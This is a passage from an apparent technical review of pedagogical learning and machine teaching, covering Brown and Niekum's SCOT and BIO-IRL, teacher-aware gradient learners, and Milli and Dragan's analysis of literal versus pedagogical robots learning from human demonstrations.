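Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best possible code would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. If the pair agrees in advance how the assistant should respond to sequences of her actions, the guarantee stays at 63 per cent, but they get there faster. Their total shortfall from that level over T rounds then grows roughly with the square root of T instead of T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds.

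The guarantee applies when the assistant's partner also follows her half of the method. She has to use all her past preferences to calculate which code would suit the pair best, then stay with it while the assistant catches up. Someone making dinner is more likely to change her signals as soon as the robot misreads one.

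## Learning algorithms built to expect chosen examples

In the cooking game, the robot worked out complete strategies for itself and its partner before the first move. A simpler approach is to have a standard learning algorithm assume that someone picked its examples to be informative. Researchers built several such learners between 2017 and 2022, which usually beat the same algorithms without the assumption. The meaning of these results depends on who picked the examples. If the program that picks them is also the learner's model of a teacher, the learner cannot be wrong about its teacher, so the test measures only the gain from a correct assumption.

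### How demonstrations rule out reward functions

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began on the teacher's side, by asking how few demonstrations would be enough to teach a task to an ordinary IRL program. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of a square, so learning the reward function means finding the weights. If an expert takes action a in some state, the weights must make a at least as valuable as every alternative b:

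w · (expected features after a − expected features after b) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and the expected features are how often the expert will meet each feature from then on, with later encounters counting for less. With two weights, each inequality rules out all the weights on one side of a line through the plane of possible weights. The remaining side is called a half-space. Several demonstrations leave only the region where their half-spaces overlap.

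Their example is a grid three squares wide and two high, with the exit in the top left corner. The top middle square is grey and the rest are white. From the top right corner, a person can reach the exit in two moves across the grey square or in four moves around it. Suppose she goes around, and a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step into the future. Then white squares must have a zero or negative weight, or she would have no reason to leave, and the grey weight must be at most 2.539 times the white one. If she loses 1 point on a white square, she loses at least 2.539 on a grey one.

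If the same person starts from the bottom middle square, she can reach the exit in two moves whether or not she crosses the grey square. Avoiding it then shows only that grey is no better than white. Her behaviour is optimal in both cases, but the first demonstration narrows the range of possible weights much further.

Doubling all the weights leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so Brown and Niekum aim only for the region of weights under which everything the expert does is optimal. A learner that finds any weights in this region will act as well as the expert, unless the weights make every state equally good.

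Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), first computes the expert's best behaviour in every state, lists the half-spaces that follow from it, and removes the redundant ones. Then it generates a demonstration from each possible starting state and records which half-spaces each reveals. It repeatedly picks the demonstration that reveals the most half-spaces not yet covered, until the whole list is covered.

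This procedure is fast, but it does not always find the smallest set. Brown and Niekum state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. That is the standard bound on how much of a list such a procedure covers with a fixed number of picks. The standard bound on the number of picks needed to cover the whole list is weaker and loosens as the list grows.

They tested SCOT on 20 random grids, each with 81 squares and eight features. It chose about 17 single-step demonstrations per grid on average. An ordinary Bayesian IRL program that learned from these demonstrations took a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states, compared with 10.1 per cent when it learned from about the same number of steps drawn at random from the expert's behaviour. An older method, which estimates how much of the space of weights is left, stopped after eight or nine demonstrations, and the program was then wrong in 18.6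 per cent of states. That method also took nearly three hours per grid, while SCOT took about a second. The learner was literal in all these tests, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of demonstrations, as in Ho and colleagues' tile experiment.

### A learner that judges the lesson

Brown and Niekum then used SCOT inside a learner, which they call Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL, or BIO-IRL. It looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look both competent and well chosen:

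P(demonstrations | R) ∝ exp(−λ × information gap) × ordinary Boltzmann likelihood

To find the information gap for a candidate reward function R, the learner runs SCOT to generate the demonstrations a good teacher of R would have shown, and keeps only as many as it has received. It then scores each set, SCOT's and the one it received, on how well it reveals the half-spaces that define R, by comparing the angles of their boundaries. The information gap is the difference between the two scores.

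The parameter λ measures the learner's confidence that its teacher is informative. At λ = 0 the first factor is always 1, which gives ordinary Bayesian IRL. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the likelihood of R by 0.90 at λ = 1, by 0.37 at λ = 10 and by about 1/22,000 at λ = 100. So λ plays the same role as α, the teacher's selectivity, in Shafto and colleagues' model.

Unlike that model, BIO-IRL compares the lesson with a single ideal lesson instead of calculating how likely a teacher would be to give each possible lesson. It also ignores the sign of the difference between the two lessons, so if a person found a better set of demonstrations than SCOT did, it would count against the true reward function just as a worse set would.

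Brown and Niekum illustrate BIO-IRL with a row of orange, white and black states. One short demonstration fits several sets of preferences, and ordinary Bayesian IRL gives them all the same likelihood. BIO-IRL favours the one in which orange and black are equally good and both are better than white. If black were the best colour, a good teacher would have shown this more clearly by walking all the way from the far left to the right. The demonstration is shorter than that, so the learner infers that the teacher meant to show something else.

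The main test was a simulated sorting task, in which someone moves a ball across a table into one of four corner bins. The reward function has a weight for each bin and one for the table. Brown and Niekum drew 50 random reward functions, generated demonstrations for each with SCOT, and gave the demonstrations one at a time to ordinary Bayesian IRL and to BIO-IRL with λ = 100. BIO-IRL learned to sort well from fewer demonstrations.

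In this test, SCOT was both the teacher and the learner's model of the teacher. After three demonstrations, for instance, the learner evaluates the true reward function by comparing the demonstrations it received with the first three that SCOT picks for that function. These are the same three, provided SCOT settles ties the same way each time, so the gap is zero and no value of λ can penalize the true reward function. This is why a setting as extreme as 100 did no harm.

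A person who gave equally sensible demonstrations in a different order would create a gap for the true reward function. At λ = 100, even a small gap could lead the learner to reject that function if another happened to fit the demonstrations better. Brown and Niekum did not test BIO-IRL with demonstrations from people or with uninformative ones, and they gave random demonstrations only to the ordinary program. Their result shows how much a learner can gain when it is exactly right about its teacher. They leave estimating a teacher's informativeness to future work.

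### Text patterns taught by people

Two years earlier, Ouyang and Frank had tested a pedagogical learner on lessons that people wrote about regular expressions, the formulas programmers use to describe patterns in text. Thirty-nine people recruited on Mechanical Turk taught four rules, described to them in plain English. A string had to consist of three or more a's, consist of exactly five digits, end in s, or be enclosed in square brackets. The teachers typed as many example strings as they liked, from 1 to 13 per lesson, and marked each one as matching the rule or not.

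Teachers often taught by contrast. After giving 12345 as a match for the five-digit rule, a teacher might give 1234 as a non-match. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that differed by only a couple of characters, they found 3.27 groups per lesson, compared with about five if the strings had been shuffled among lessons. Teachers began 102 groups with a match and 28 with a non-match. In the rectangle game, however, teachers put outside points near the edge but not especially near the inside points. A learner whose model of teaching came from the rectangle game would miss this use of contrast.

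Ten other people then tried to guess the rule from each lesson. Many lessons worked well, but some learners concluded that the five digits had to be in increasing order, which the teachers who typed 12345 had probably not considered. Learners in Aboody's study of rules also considered answers that the teachers had not thought to rule out.

The machine learners faced a much easier version of the problem, because they chose among only three rules per task. For the zip-code task, the rules were five digits, any five characters, and any number of digits. The literal learner started out preferring shorter rules and could tolerate some wrong labels. The pedagogical learner expected a teacher who preferred short lessons that would lead the literal learner to the right rule. To make the calculation possible, Ouyang and Frank limited the teacher's options to lessons that people had written for one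 of the rules. The pedagogical learner therefore had a list of real human lessons that included the one it was about to receive.

In the best case, the pedagogical learner gave the correct rule a probability of about 0.8, and the literal learner gave it 0.25. The literal learner did worse than a random guess among three rules, probably because the correct rule was not always the shortest. When the pedagogical learner assumed α = 1, it did no better than the literal learner, but Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may be more selective than α = 1 implies. The two learners also tied when the literal learner was so tolerant of wrong labels that it hardly learned anything, because the pedagogical learner uses the literal learner to predict which examples the teacher will choose.

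These results are better evidence about human teaching than the ball-sorting test, because people who had never heard of the model wrote the lessons. But Ouyang and Frank asked all of them to teach, and didn't test any learner on strings that nobody had chosen. The learner also had only three rules to consider and a complete list of likely lessons, so the 0.8 is closer to an upper limit than to what a learner would achieve with thousands of possible patterns.

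People mislabelled 6.6 per cent of the examples in their lessons, which clearly violated the model. The literal learner can treat a wrong label as an error, but the pedagogical learner assumes that the teacher never makes one. A single wrong label therefore gives the true rule a probability of zero, however good the rest of the lesson is. Ouyang and Frank warn that such errors may be especially damaging to learners who expect help.

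### Learning from the examples a teacher passed over

BIO-IRL has to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward function, and Ouyang and Frank's learner needs a short list of rules. Most machine learning programs instead adjust a set of numbers, called parameters, slightly after each example, in the direction that would have reduced their error. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) added pedagogical reasoning to this procedure in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*.

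At each step, a teacher who knows the right parameters receives a random batch of about 20 examples. The learner reports its current prediction for each, and the teacher picks the example that should bring a literal learner's parameters closest to the target. The learner makes the ordinary adjustment for that example and then a second one:

second adjustment = −2βη² × (gradient of the chosen example − average gradient expected from such a teacher)

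The gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that would increase the error fastest, so a learner changes its parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of an ordinary step, and β measures how selective the learner assumes the teacher is. At β = 0, the learner uses ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

A small example shows what the second adjustment does. Suppose the output is always the input times a fixed number. The true number is 1, and the learner's current estimate of it is 0. The batch has two examples: input 1 with output 1, and input 2 with output 2. The error is half the squared difference between prediction and output, the learning rate is 0.1 and β is 10.

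| Example the learner receives | Literal learner's new estimate | Pedagogical learner's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Input 2, output 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Input 1, output 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Average, if someone picks at random | 0.25 | 0.24 |

A helpful teacher picks input 2 because it moves the estimate further towards 1. The pedagogical learner infers that the teacher wanted a large move, so it moves further still. If it receives input 1, it infers that the teacher rejected a large move and that the target is close to 0 or even below it, so it ends up further from the truth than it started. With a teacher who picks at random, these effects roughly cancel. The learner gains nothing on average, but its estimates vary more than a literal learner's.

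Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern. With a program as the teacher, the pedagogical learner clearly beat a literal learner with the same teacher on linear regression, image classification, simplifying equations and an IRL task with a grid of 64 squares. It kept an advantage even when it could compare the chosen example with only one that the teacher had passed over. They also prove that the pedagogical learner makes at least as much progress as the literal learner at a given step if β is large enough and the best example in the batch is better than the runner-up in a specific sense. The proof assumes that the teacher follows the rule the learner expects.

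Yuan and colleagues also tried a teacher who always picked the least helpful true example. A literal learner barely improved, but a learner with a negative β still learned well. However, they chose the sign of β to match the teacher, so the learner did not have to discover that its teacher was unhelpful. Warner and colleagues similarly described misleading players in the boat game by setting α to −1.

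Yuan and colleagues' study with people is the most informative test of these learners because it includes teachers who do not fit the model. Twenty university students taught the rewards on five maps of 25 squares each. At each step, the program drew arrows on ten random squares, and the student picked the arrow that would help the learner most. Each student taught both a literal and a pedagogical learner on every map, in random order. The pedagogical learner ended closer to the true rewards and collected more reward than the literal one on all five maps (p < 0.01 for every measure). It learned less from the students than from the program, as expected if people do not teach exactly as the model predicts.

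When a random picker replaced the students, the pedagogical learner had no advantage and its results varied much more. Yuan and colleagues call this over-interpretation, because the learner read meaning into choices that had none.

Two features of the study made it easier for people to teach this learner. Unlike a robot that watches someone cook, the learner could see all ten arrows and so knew exactly which ones the student teaching it had rejected. The students also saw the learner's current map of rewards after every step, so if it read too much into one arrow, they could correct the mistake with the next. A learner that draws strong conclusions from few examples will do less harm if its teacher can see those conclusions.

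### A learner that gains without a model of its teacher

In 2022, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained simulated robots that seem to combine a pedagogical teacher with a pedagogical learner, though the learner, which they call pragmatic, works differently from the others. The robots must build any of 35 arrangements of three blocks, and one movement can serve several goals. If the green block is already next to the red one, moving the blue block to the red one could mean "put blue next to red" or "put all three together".

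The teacher and learner are programs with the same architecture. The teacher first practises every arrangement by trial and error. In the pedagogical version, it earns an extra reward whenever it can correctly infer its own goal from its movements, which steers it toward movements that fit only one goal. In situations that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues picked for being prone to ambiguity, the extra reward reduced the share of ambiguous demonstrations from 64 to 9 per cent.

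The learner can earn the same extra reward for its own movements. When it watches a demonstration, it infers the goal that would have made it most likely to move that way itself. It has no model of the teacher's behaviour, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't consider how a teacher chooses what to show. The extra reward leads it to pursue different goals in more distinct ways, which seems to help it tell the teacher's goals apart.

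| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred correctly, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals inferred correctly, 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 31% | 50% | 75% |
| Ordinary | With extra reward | 61% | 85% | 76% |
| Pedagogical | Ordinary | 50% | 63% | 80% |
| Pedagogical | With extra reward | 69% | 89% | 85% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the extra reward raised the learner's accuracy by about 30 percentage points with the ordinary teacher and by about 20 with the pedagogical one. If the improvement came mainly from trusting the teacher, it should have been larger with the pedagogical teacher, so it must come mainly from something else. The table therefore offers little evidence about what happens when a learner wrongly assumes its teacher is pedagogical, even though it pairs each learner with each teacher.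 With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the extra reward hardly mattered with the ordinary teacher.

During training, the teacher also told the learner whether it had inferred the goal correctly, and the learner kept only the demonstrations for which it had. This feedback protects the learner from wrong inferences. BIO-IRL lacks this protection because it receives no such feedback.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also report a simpler game in which a player draws two coloured balls. Drawing orange then pink achieves two goals at once, while pink then orange achieves only one of them. An ordinary teacher used both orders, and could identify its own goal from its own demonstrations 82 per cent of the time. The pedagogical teacher used only the unambiguous order and could identify its goal every time. In the same game, the pair with both extra rewards learned to reach every goal in half the time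 the ordinary pair needed.

### Better teachers for literal learners

Recent work on machine teaching, the study of how to pick the best examples for a given learning algorithm, has mostly kept the learner simple and improved the teacher. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended SCOT to several environments. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave a learner with a reward function that fails in another. For example, no number of demonstrations on a map without grey squares can reveal the penalty for entering one.

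The teacher can also give feedback other than demonstrations. It can say which of two paths is better, correct a path, or stop the learner partway. In a small example with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each action an expert takes is better than all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between paths narrowed down the weights most, because they can rank two bad paths as well as identify a good one.

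Larian and colleagues' algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, first picks the environments that together reveal the most half-spaces and then picks the feedback within them. They tested it on two families of 50 small maps that shared a reward function, and held out 10 maps from each family. In the plain grid worlds, a learner taught this way lost no reward on the held-out maps, whichever kind of feedback it received. In the family with lava to avoid, it lost almost none. Learners that received the same amount of feedback at random did worse on both.

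Those learners used an ordinary IRL method that takes feedback literally, so they could not trust a teacher too much. But the teacher was a program that knew the true weights and never made a mistake. Larian and colleagues leave imperfect human feedback to later work.

A teacher who knows the right answer must also know what the learner still lacks. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the teacher gets this wrong. In preference learning, a person compares two options and says which is better. Usually the robot picks the pair. Since it does not know the answer, it can at best halve the remaining possibilities on average, gaining one bit of information per question. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that eliminates three quarters of them, which gives the robot two bits.

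In simulations with 10 to 30 reward features, a robot that picked its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach a fixed level of accuracy. A robot whose teacher knew both the answer and the robot's exact beliefs needed about 0.8. Mirenzi and Admoni then had four teachers take turns, two rounds at a time, without seeing one another's lessons, which they compare to a family teaching a robot to set the table on different days. The robot needed about 1.1 rounds per feature because each teacher spent part of her turn on things it had already learned.

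To fix this, the robot starts each teacher's turn by showing her a pair of options that reflects something it already knows. It estimates what she thinks it knows and picks the pair that best corrects her errors. This reduced teaching to about 0.95 rounds per feature. A robot that just reported its average belief helped teachers when there were 10 features, but not when there were 20 or more. Teachers had often already assumed most of what it reported.

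Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The people alternated with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot ended closer to the true reward function when it chose statements to correct the person's picture of it than when it made no statements (by 0.30 standard deviations) or reported its average belief (by 0.24). The targeted statements also led to more improvement during people's own turns than silence did (by 0.24 standard deviations), but not reliably more than reporting the average belief (p = 0.48). Mirenzi and Admoni did not analyse the rounds in which the robot picked the questions, so their finding that a teacher can halve the number of rounds rests on simulated teachers that always knew exactly what the robot believed.

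## Literal or pedagogic human: testing the wrong assumption

Most of the learners in the last section met the kind of teacher they expected. In 2019, Milli and Dragan asked what happens when a robot assumes a person is teaching but they are just doing a task, or the reverse. They proved a general result comparing the possible pairs of person and robot, then tested robots with each assumption on the routes people had taken across Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles.

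Engineers have machines learn goals from people because goals are hard to write down correctly. But a machine that learns this way needs a model of how people behave, and Milli and Dragan warn that this model may be just as hard to get right.

### Too weak and too strong

The example is the garden described earlier, where a robot learns whether the grass is off limits by watching a person cross. The pedagogical teacher always walks on the grass if it is allowed, as in the model of teaching when the selectivity α is very large.

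Suppose the person is teaching and the robot is literal. When she takes the pavement, the robot could be certain that the grass is off limits, but it gives this a probability of only 2/3. Its best guess is still right every time, so at worst it asks an unnecessary question or waits longer.

Now suppose she is just crossing the garden, the grass is allowed, and the robot assumes she is teaching it. Half the time she happens to take the pavement, and the robot becomes certain that the grass is off limits. A literal robot would make the same wrong guess but still give a 1/3 chance that the grass is allowed.

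The difference grows if the robot keeps watching. If someone takes the pavement on Monday and the grass on Tuesday, a literal robot learns that the grass is allowed. A robot that expects a perfect teacher cannot explain both walks, because a teacher would not have taken the pavement on Monday if the grass were allowed, and nobody walks on forbidden grass. The two walks together have zero probability whether or not the grass is allowed, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero.

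A robot that assumes α = 4 avoids this dead end because it allows for a rare poor choice. But if she takes the pavement three days in a row, which happens one time in eight when she chooses at random, this robot puts the odds against the grass being allowed at about 550,000 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for a literal robot.

### Four pairs in order

The proof covers every common-payoff game, meaning any situation in which the person and the robot receive the same score. The score can be the reward the robot goes on to earn or the accuracy of its inference. U(H, R) stands for the score that person H and robot R achieve together on average. H0 is the literal teacher, H1 the pedagogical teacher, R0 the literal robot and R1 the pedagogical robot. The result is

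U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

Each inequality follows directly from one assumption.

| Inequality | Assumption behind it | What it requires in practice |
|---|---|---|
| U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) | R1 is the best possible response to H1 | The robot's model of a teaching person is correct, and it makes the best use of that model |
| U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) | H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does | Trying to teach a literal robot does not backfire |
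| U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1) | R0 is the best possible response to H0 | The robot's model of a person just doing the task is correct, and it makes the best use of that model |

The person can make any mistakes in teaching, provided that her attempt to teach leaves the pair no worse off than if she had just done the task. The proof also holds at higher levels of the recursion, where the "literal" person already reasons about the robot to some depth and the "pedagogical" person reasons one level deeper.

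The middle assumption requires less than it seems to, but it can still be false. Suppose there are two possible goals. Someone just doing the task takes the route that fits her goal 90 per cent of the time, the route that fits the other goal 9 per cent of the time, and an aimless loop 1 per cent of the time. A literal robot's best guess is right about 90 per cent of the time.

In Milli and Dragan's simplest formula, a pedagogical teacher chooses each demonstration with probability proportional to the literal robot's resulting belief in the truth. That belief is 10/11 after the fitting route, 1/11 after the other route and 1/2 after the loop. She therefore loops a third of the time, and the robot's best guess is right only 77 per cent of the time. The formula accounts for what the robot would infer but not for how rarely anyone loops. The teacher model in their experiments also accounts for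 points in the task, which makes such failures less likely.

The inequalities for the robots also depend on the score. In the example with items a and b, the pedagogical learner gave the truth a higher average probability than the literal learner did, even when the teacher picked at random. This does not contradict the proof, because the best response under that score is to treat the most probable answer as certain, and neither learner does so.

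### What a designer can take from the ranking

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust because, in the chain, a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a pedagogical robot with a literal person. But these two pairs differ in the person as well as the robot, and a designer can usually choose only the robot.

The comparison also has little to do with pedagogical robots. Since R0 is the best possible partner for H0, no robot can score more than U(H0, R0) with H0, and U(H1, R0) is at least as high as that. The inequality would still hold if R1 were replaced by a robot that ignored the person entirely. It holds because a person who teaches is a better partner. This fits Malik and colleagues' simulated cooks, whose success depended much more on whether the person taught than on what the robot expected. It also supports Milli and Dragan's own suggestion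 to build robots that are easy to teach.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises the result as a learner that wrongly assumes teaching "always performs worse than the reversed case". This is correct apart from possible ties, but it is easy to misread as comparing only the two robots, when the reversed case also has a more helpful person.

The ranking helps a designer who cares only about the worst case. If the person may be either H0 or H1, the lowest score a literal robot can get is U(H0, R0), and the lowest a pedagogical robot can get is U(H0, R1), which is no higher. A designer who cares about the average needs to know how much the pedagogical robot gains with a teacher and loses without one, but the proof gives only the direction of each difference.

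### How sure the learner has to be

The example with a and b gives the sizes for one simple case, in which the pedagogical learner assumes α = 4. Both learners are certain of h2 (both items belong) after seeing b, so they differ only after seeing a.

If h1 (only a belongs) is true, the teacher has to show a. The pedagogical learner gives the truth a probability of 82/83 instead of 2/3, which improves its log loss by ln(82/83 ÷ 2/3), or 0.393 nats. If h2 is true and the teacher shows a, the pedagogical learner gives the truth 1/83 instead of 1/3 and loses ln(83/3), or 3.320 nats. Let s be the chance that a teacher of h2 shows a. The pedagogical assumption then pays on average only if

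3.320 × s < 0.393

so s must be below about 0.118. A selective teacher of h2 shows a 1 time in 82, and one who picks at random shows it half the time. If the teacher is selective with probability q, then s = q/82 + (1 − q)/2. This is below 0.118 only when q is above about 0.78.

The break-even point depends on how selective the learner assumes the teacher is. In each row of the following table, the teacher either is exactly that selective or picks at random.

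| Selectivity the learner assumes (α) | Its probability for h1 after seeing a | How likely such a teacher must be for the assumption to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.988 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.99998 | 92% |

Assuming a larger α requires more certainty because the possible gain is limited, while the loss can keep growing. When h1 is true, the learner can gain at most ln(3/2), or 0.405 nats, over a literal learner, and assuming α = 2 already achieves about three quarters of that. When h2 is true and the teacher shows a, each extra unit of α adds roughly 1.1 nats to the loss.

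These thresholds apply to log loss in this one example, not to a learner that acts on its best guess.

### The coloured tiles again

To compare real people with the model, Milli and Dragan reused the routes from the tile experiment, in which some people just crossed a grid and others tried to show an observer which of three colours were safe. Each robot began with the eight possible reward functions equally likely, updated its beliefs after every move, and chose the most probable function at the end. The robots were scored on how often they chose correctly, and a random guess would be right one time in eight.

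The pedagogical robot used Ho and colleagues' step-by-step model of a teacher. It did better than the literal robot on routes simulated from this model, as the theory predicts.

With real people, the pairs came out in this order, from best to worst:

1. Literal robot, people trying to teach
2. Pedagogical robot, people trying to teach
3. Literal robot, people just doing the task
4. Pedagogical robot, people just doing the task

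With people who were trying to teach, the pedagogical robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant. The theory had predicted it would do best.

Milli and Dragan infer that the robot should be literal whether or not the person is teaching, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. The significant gap they report is between the top pair and the bottom pair, and part of it comes from the people, since routes meant as lessons are easier for an ordinary algorithm to learn from. With people who were trying to teach, the two robots did not perform significantly differently. The safer conclusion is that the pedagogical robot got no measurable benefit from the behaviour it was designed to interpret. That is still surprising, because its model predicted these people's moves better than the literal model did.

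The score also limits what the test can show. A robot that gets two of the three colours right scores the same as one that gets none right, and overconfidence affects the score only if it changes the robot's best guess. Everyone also crossed the same grid, so the result may depend on its layout.

Milli and Dragan took their models' settings from Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them so that simulated routes looked like people's routes. Nobody had tuned them to help a robot infer rewards. The temperature (1/β) may matter in particular. Ho and colleagues' simulated person who just does the task has a temperature of 0.08, and so almost never takes a move worth 2 points less than the best one. Their literal observer expects a person with a temperature of 3, who would take such a move about half as often as the best one. The observer therefore infers little from any single step. If Milli and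 Dragan's literal robot also expected a temperature of 3, some of its robustness may come from expecting mistakes rather than from doubting that the person is teaching.

### People who teach some of the time

The pedagogical robot beat the literal one with simulated teachers, so the problem had to come from how real teachers differ from simulated ones. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were behaving like literal teachers, so they compared how well each model described each person. The literal model was the better description for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, while the pedagogical model was the better description for only 70.0 per cent of those trying to teach. With about 30 people in each group, the true share of teachers better described by the pedagogical model could plausibly be anywhere from about half to over 80 per cent.

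They then simulated a group in which 70 per cent of demonstrations came from the pedagogical model and the rest from the literal one. The pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. These figures imply that the pedagogical robot was still right on about two thirds of the literal demonstrations, far above chance, and that the break-even point in this task, scored by best guesses, is below 70 per cent. In the example with a and b, scored by log loss, a 70 per cent chance of a selective teacher would not have been enough to break even.

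People might also switch between teaching and doing within a single route. Milli and Dragan modeled this with a simulated person who chooses each move from the pedagogical model with a fixed probability, the mixing weight, and otherwise from the literal model. A weight of 0.5 fitted the teaching group as a whole best, but even weights of 0.01 and 0.99 fitted far better than either model alone.

The likely reason is that each pure model assigns almost zero probability to a few of the moves people make. Suppose a move has a probability of one in a million under the pedagogical model and 1/4 under the literal model. The move lowers the pedagogical model's log-likelihood by 13.8 nats, but mixing in 1 per cent of the literal model reduces this penalty to 6.0. A few such moves can determine which model fits best, so a model can fit much better without being a much better account of how people teach.

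| Simulated teachers | Pedagogical robot's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a mixing weight of 0.5 | 97% |
| Each person has the weight that best fits their own routes | 90% |
| 70% of demonstrations are pedagogical, 30% literal | 90% |

The estimated weights varied a lot between people and fell roughly into two clusters. This probably explains why individual weights did more damage than a shared weight of 0.5. Someone who teaches on half of their moves gives the robot several useful steps on nearly every route, while someone who hardly ever teaches gives it whole routes that it will misread.

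Neither mixture fully explains the results, however. In these simulations, the pedagogical robot at 90 per cent still did better than the literal robot, but with the real teaching group it did slightly worse. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that this is the strongest reason to prefer the literal robot.

One possible explanation is that people gave incomplete lessons. Someone might loop over orange to show that it is safe, then head for the goal without crossing cyan, which is also safe. The pedagogical robot may take the omission as a sign that cyan is dangerous, much as the children in the toy experiments took one squeak to mean that there was nothing else to find. A literal robot would draw a weaker conclusion. Milli and Dragan did not test this explanation.

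### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

The pedagogical robot did not improve when Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture as its model of people and tested it with the real routes, even though the mixture fits the teaching group much better. Their introduction describes the robot estimating how pedagogical each person is, but the test they report gives everyone the same mixing weight, so it doesn't show whether estimating a weight for each person would help.

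They explain the failure by noting that a model can predict behaviour well without being good for inferring goals. Their proof uses two goals, A and B, three behaviours, and nine observations. Two models agree about people with goal A but not about people with goal B.

| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A: observations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal B: observations | 0 | 2 | 4 |
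| Goal A: both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B: model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B: model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Predictive likelihood is the probability a model assigns to all the observed behaviour, given the goals. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for model 2, so the likelihood is four times higher under model 1.

Inferential likelihood is the probability that a learner using the model would give to all the true goals after seeing the behaviour. With either model, the learner is certain of the goal after behaviour 1 or 3. If the goals are equally likely beforehand, a learner who sees behaviour 2 gives each goal 1/2 under model 1, but gives A 1/3 and B 2/3 under model 2. Behaviour 2 occurs once with goal A and twice with goal B, so model 1 scores (1/2)³ = 1/8 (0.125) and model 2 scores (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27 (about 0.148). Model 2 is therefore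 better for inferring the goals, even though it predicts the behaviour less well.

The paper prints model 2's score as (1/3)(2/3)³, or about 0.099, which would contradict the claim. This appears to be a misprint, because the paper's tables give 4/27.

The example depends on a mismatch that Milli and Dragan do not discuss. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, but the learner starts from even odds even though six of the nine observations involve goal B. Model 2 exaggerates how often people with goal B show behaviour 2, which happens to offset the wrong starting odds. If the learner starts from odds of 1 to 2, model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 falls to 16/125 (0.128). In general, no other model does better on average than the true one with the right prior.

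Models of people are never exactly true, however, so the problem can arise even with the right prior. Imagine people walking down a corridor to one of two equally popular doors. Whichever door they want, 90 per cent keep to the right of the corridor. At the end, 80 per cent go straight to the door they want and the others try the wrong one first. One model includes the habit of keeping right but treats the first door tried as a coin toss. Another includes how often people try the right door first but treats the side of the corridor as a coin toss.

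The model that includes the corridor habit predicts behaviour better than the model that includes the doors, with an average log loss of 1.02 nats against 1.19. But it gives no information about which door a person wants, while the door model identifies the right one 80 per cent of the time. Much of a route across the coloured tiles may likewise reflect habits unrelated to which colours are safe. A mixture could therefore get better at predicting how people turn corners or double back without becoming any more informative about the colours.

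Milli and Dragan suggest choosing the model by how well it infers known goals instead. This is harder to compute, because each fitting step has to sum over every candidate reward function. With only eight candidates the sum would be short, but they did not try it.

### Later tests with people

No published study seems to have repeated the reanalysis with new demonstrations. In 2020, Ho and colleagues returned to the same routes with their own machine observers. They report that these followed the same pattern as human observers, who were slightly more accurate when they expected a lesson. This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's result, but Ho and colleagues used a different score, which averaged the probability that an observer gave to the right answer for each colour. As with a and b, a small advantage on that kind of score does not show that the assumption is safe.

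Evidence from other tasks is more favourable. Yuan and colleagues' pedagogical learner beat a literal one when university students taught it, although the students could see and correct its mistakes. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) tested learning from language, where a listener either follows an instruction or uses a description of what is valuable. In an online experiment, the models inferred rewards well from what people said. Combining this inference with ordinary reinforcement learning sped up learning and reduced the reward lost along the way.

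Language removes one source of doubt, because someone who tells a listener which mushrooms are good is clearly trying to communicate. The listener can still be wrong about what the speaker is trying to help with. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated this mistake in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, citing Milli and Dragan's warning. In the simulation, a speaker helps a listener choose among mushrooms with different features, such as colour and spots. She may be thinking only of the patch in front of them, or of many future patches as well. Sumers and colleagues call the number of patches she considers her horizon.

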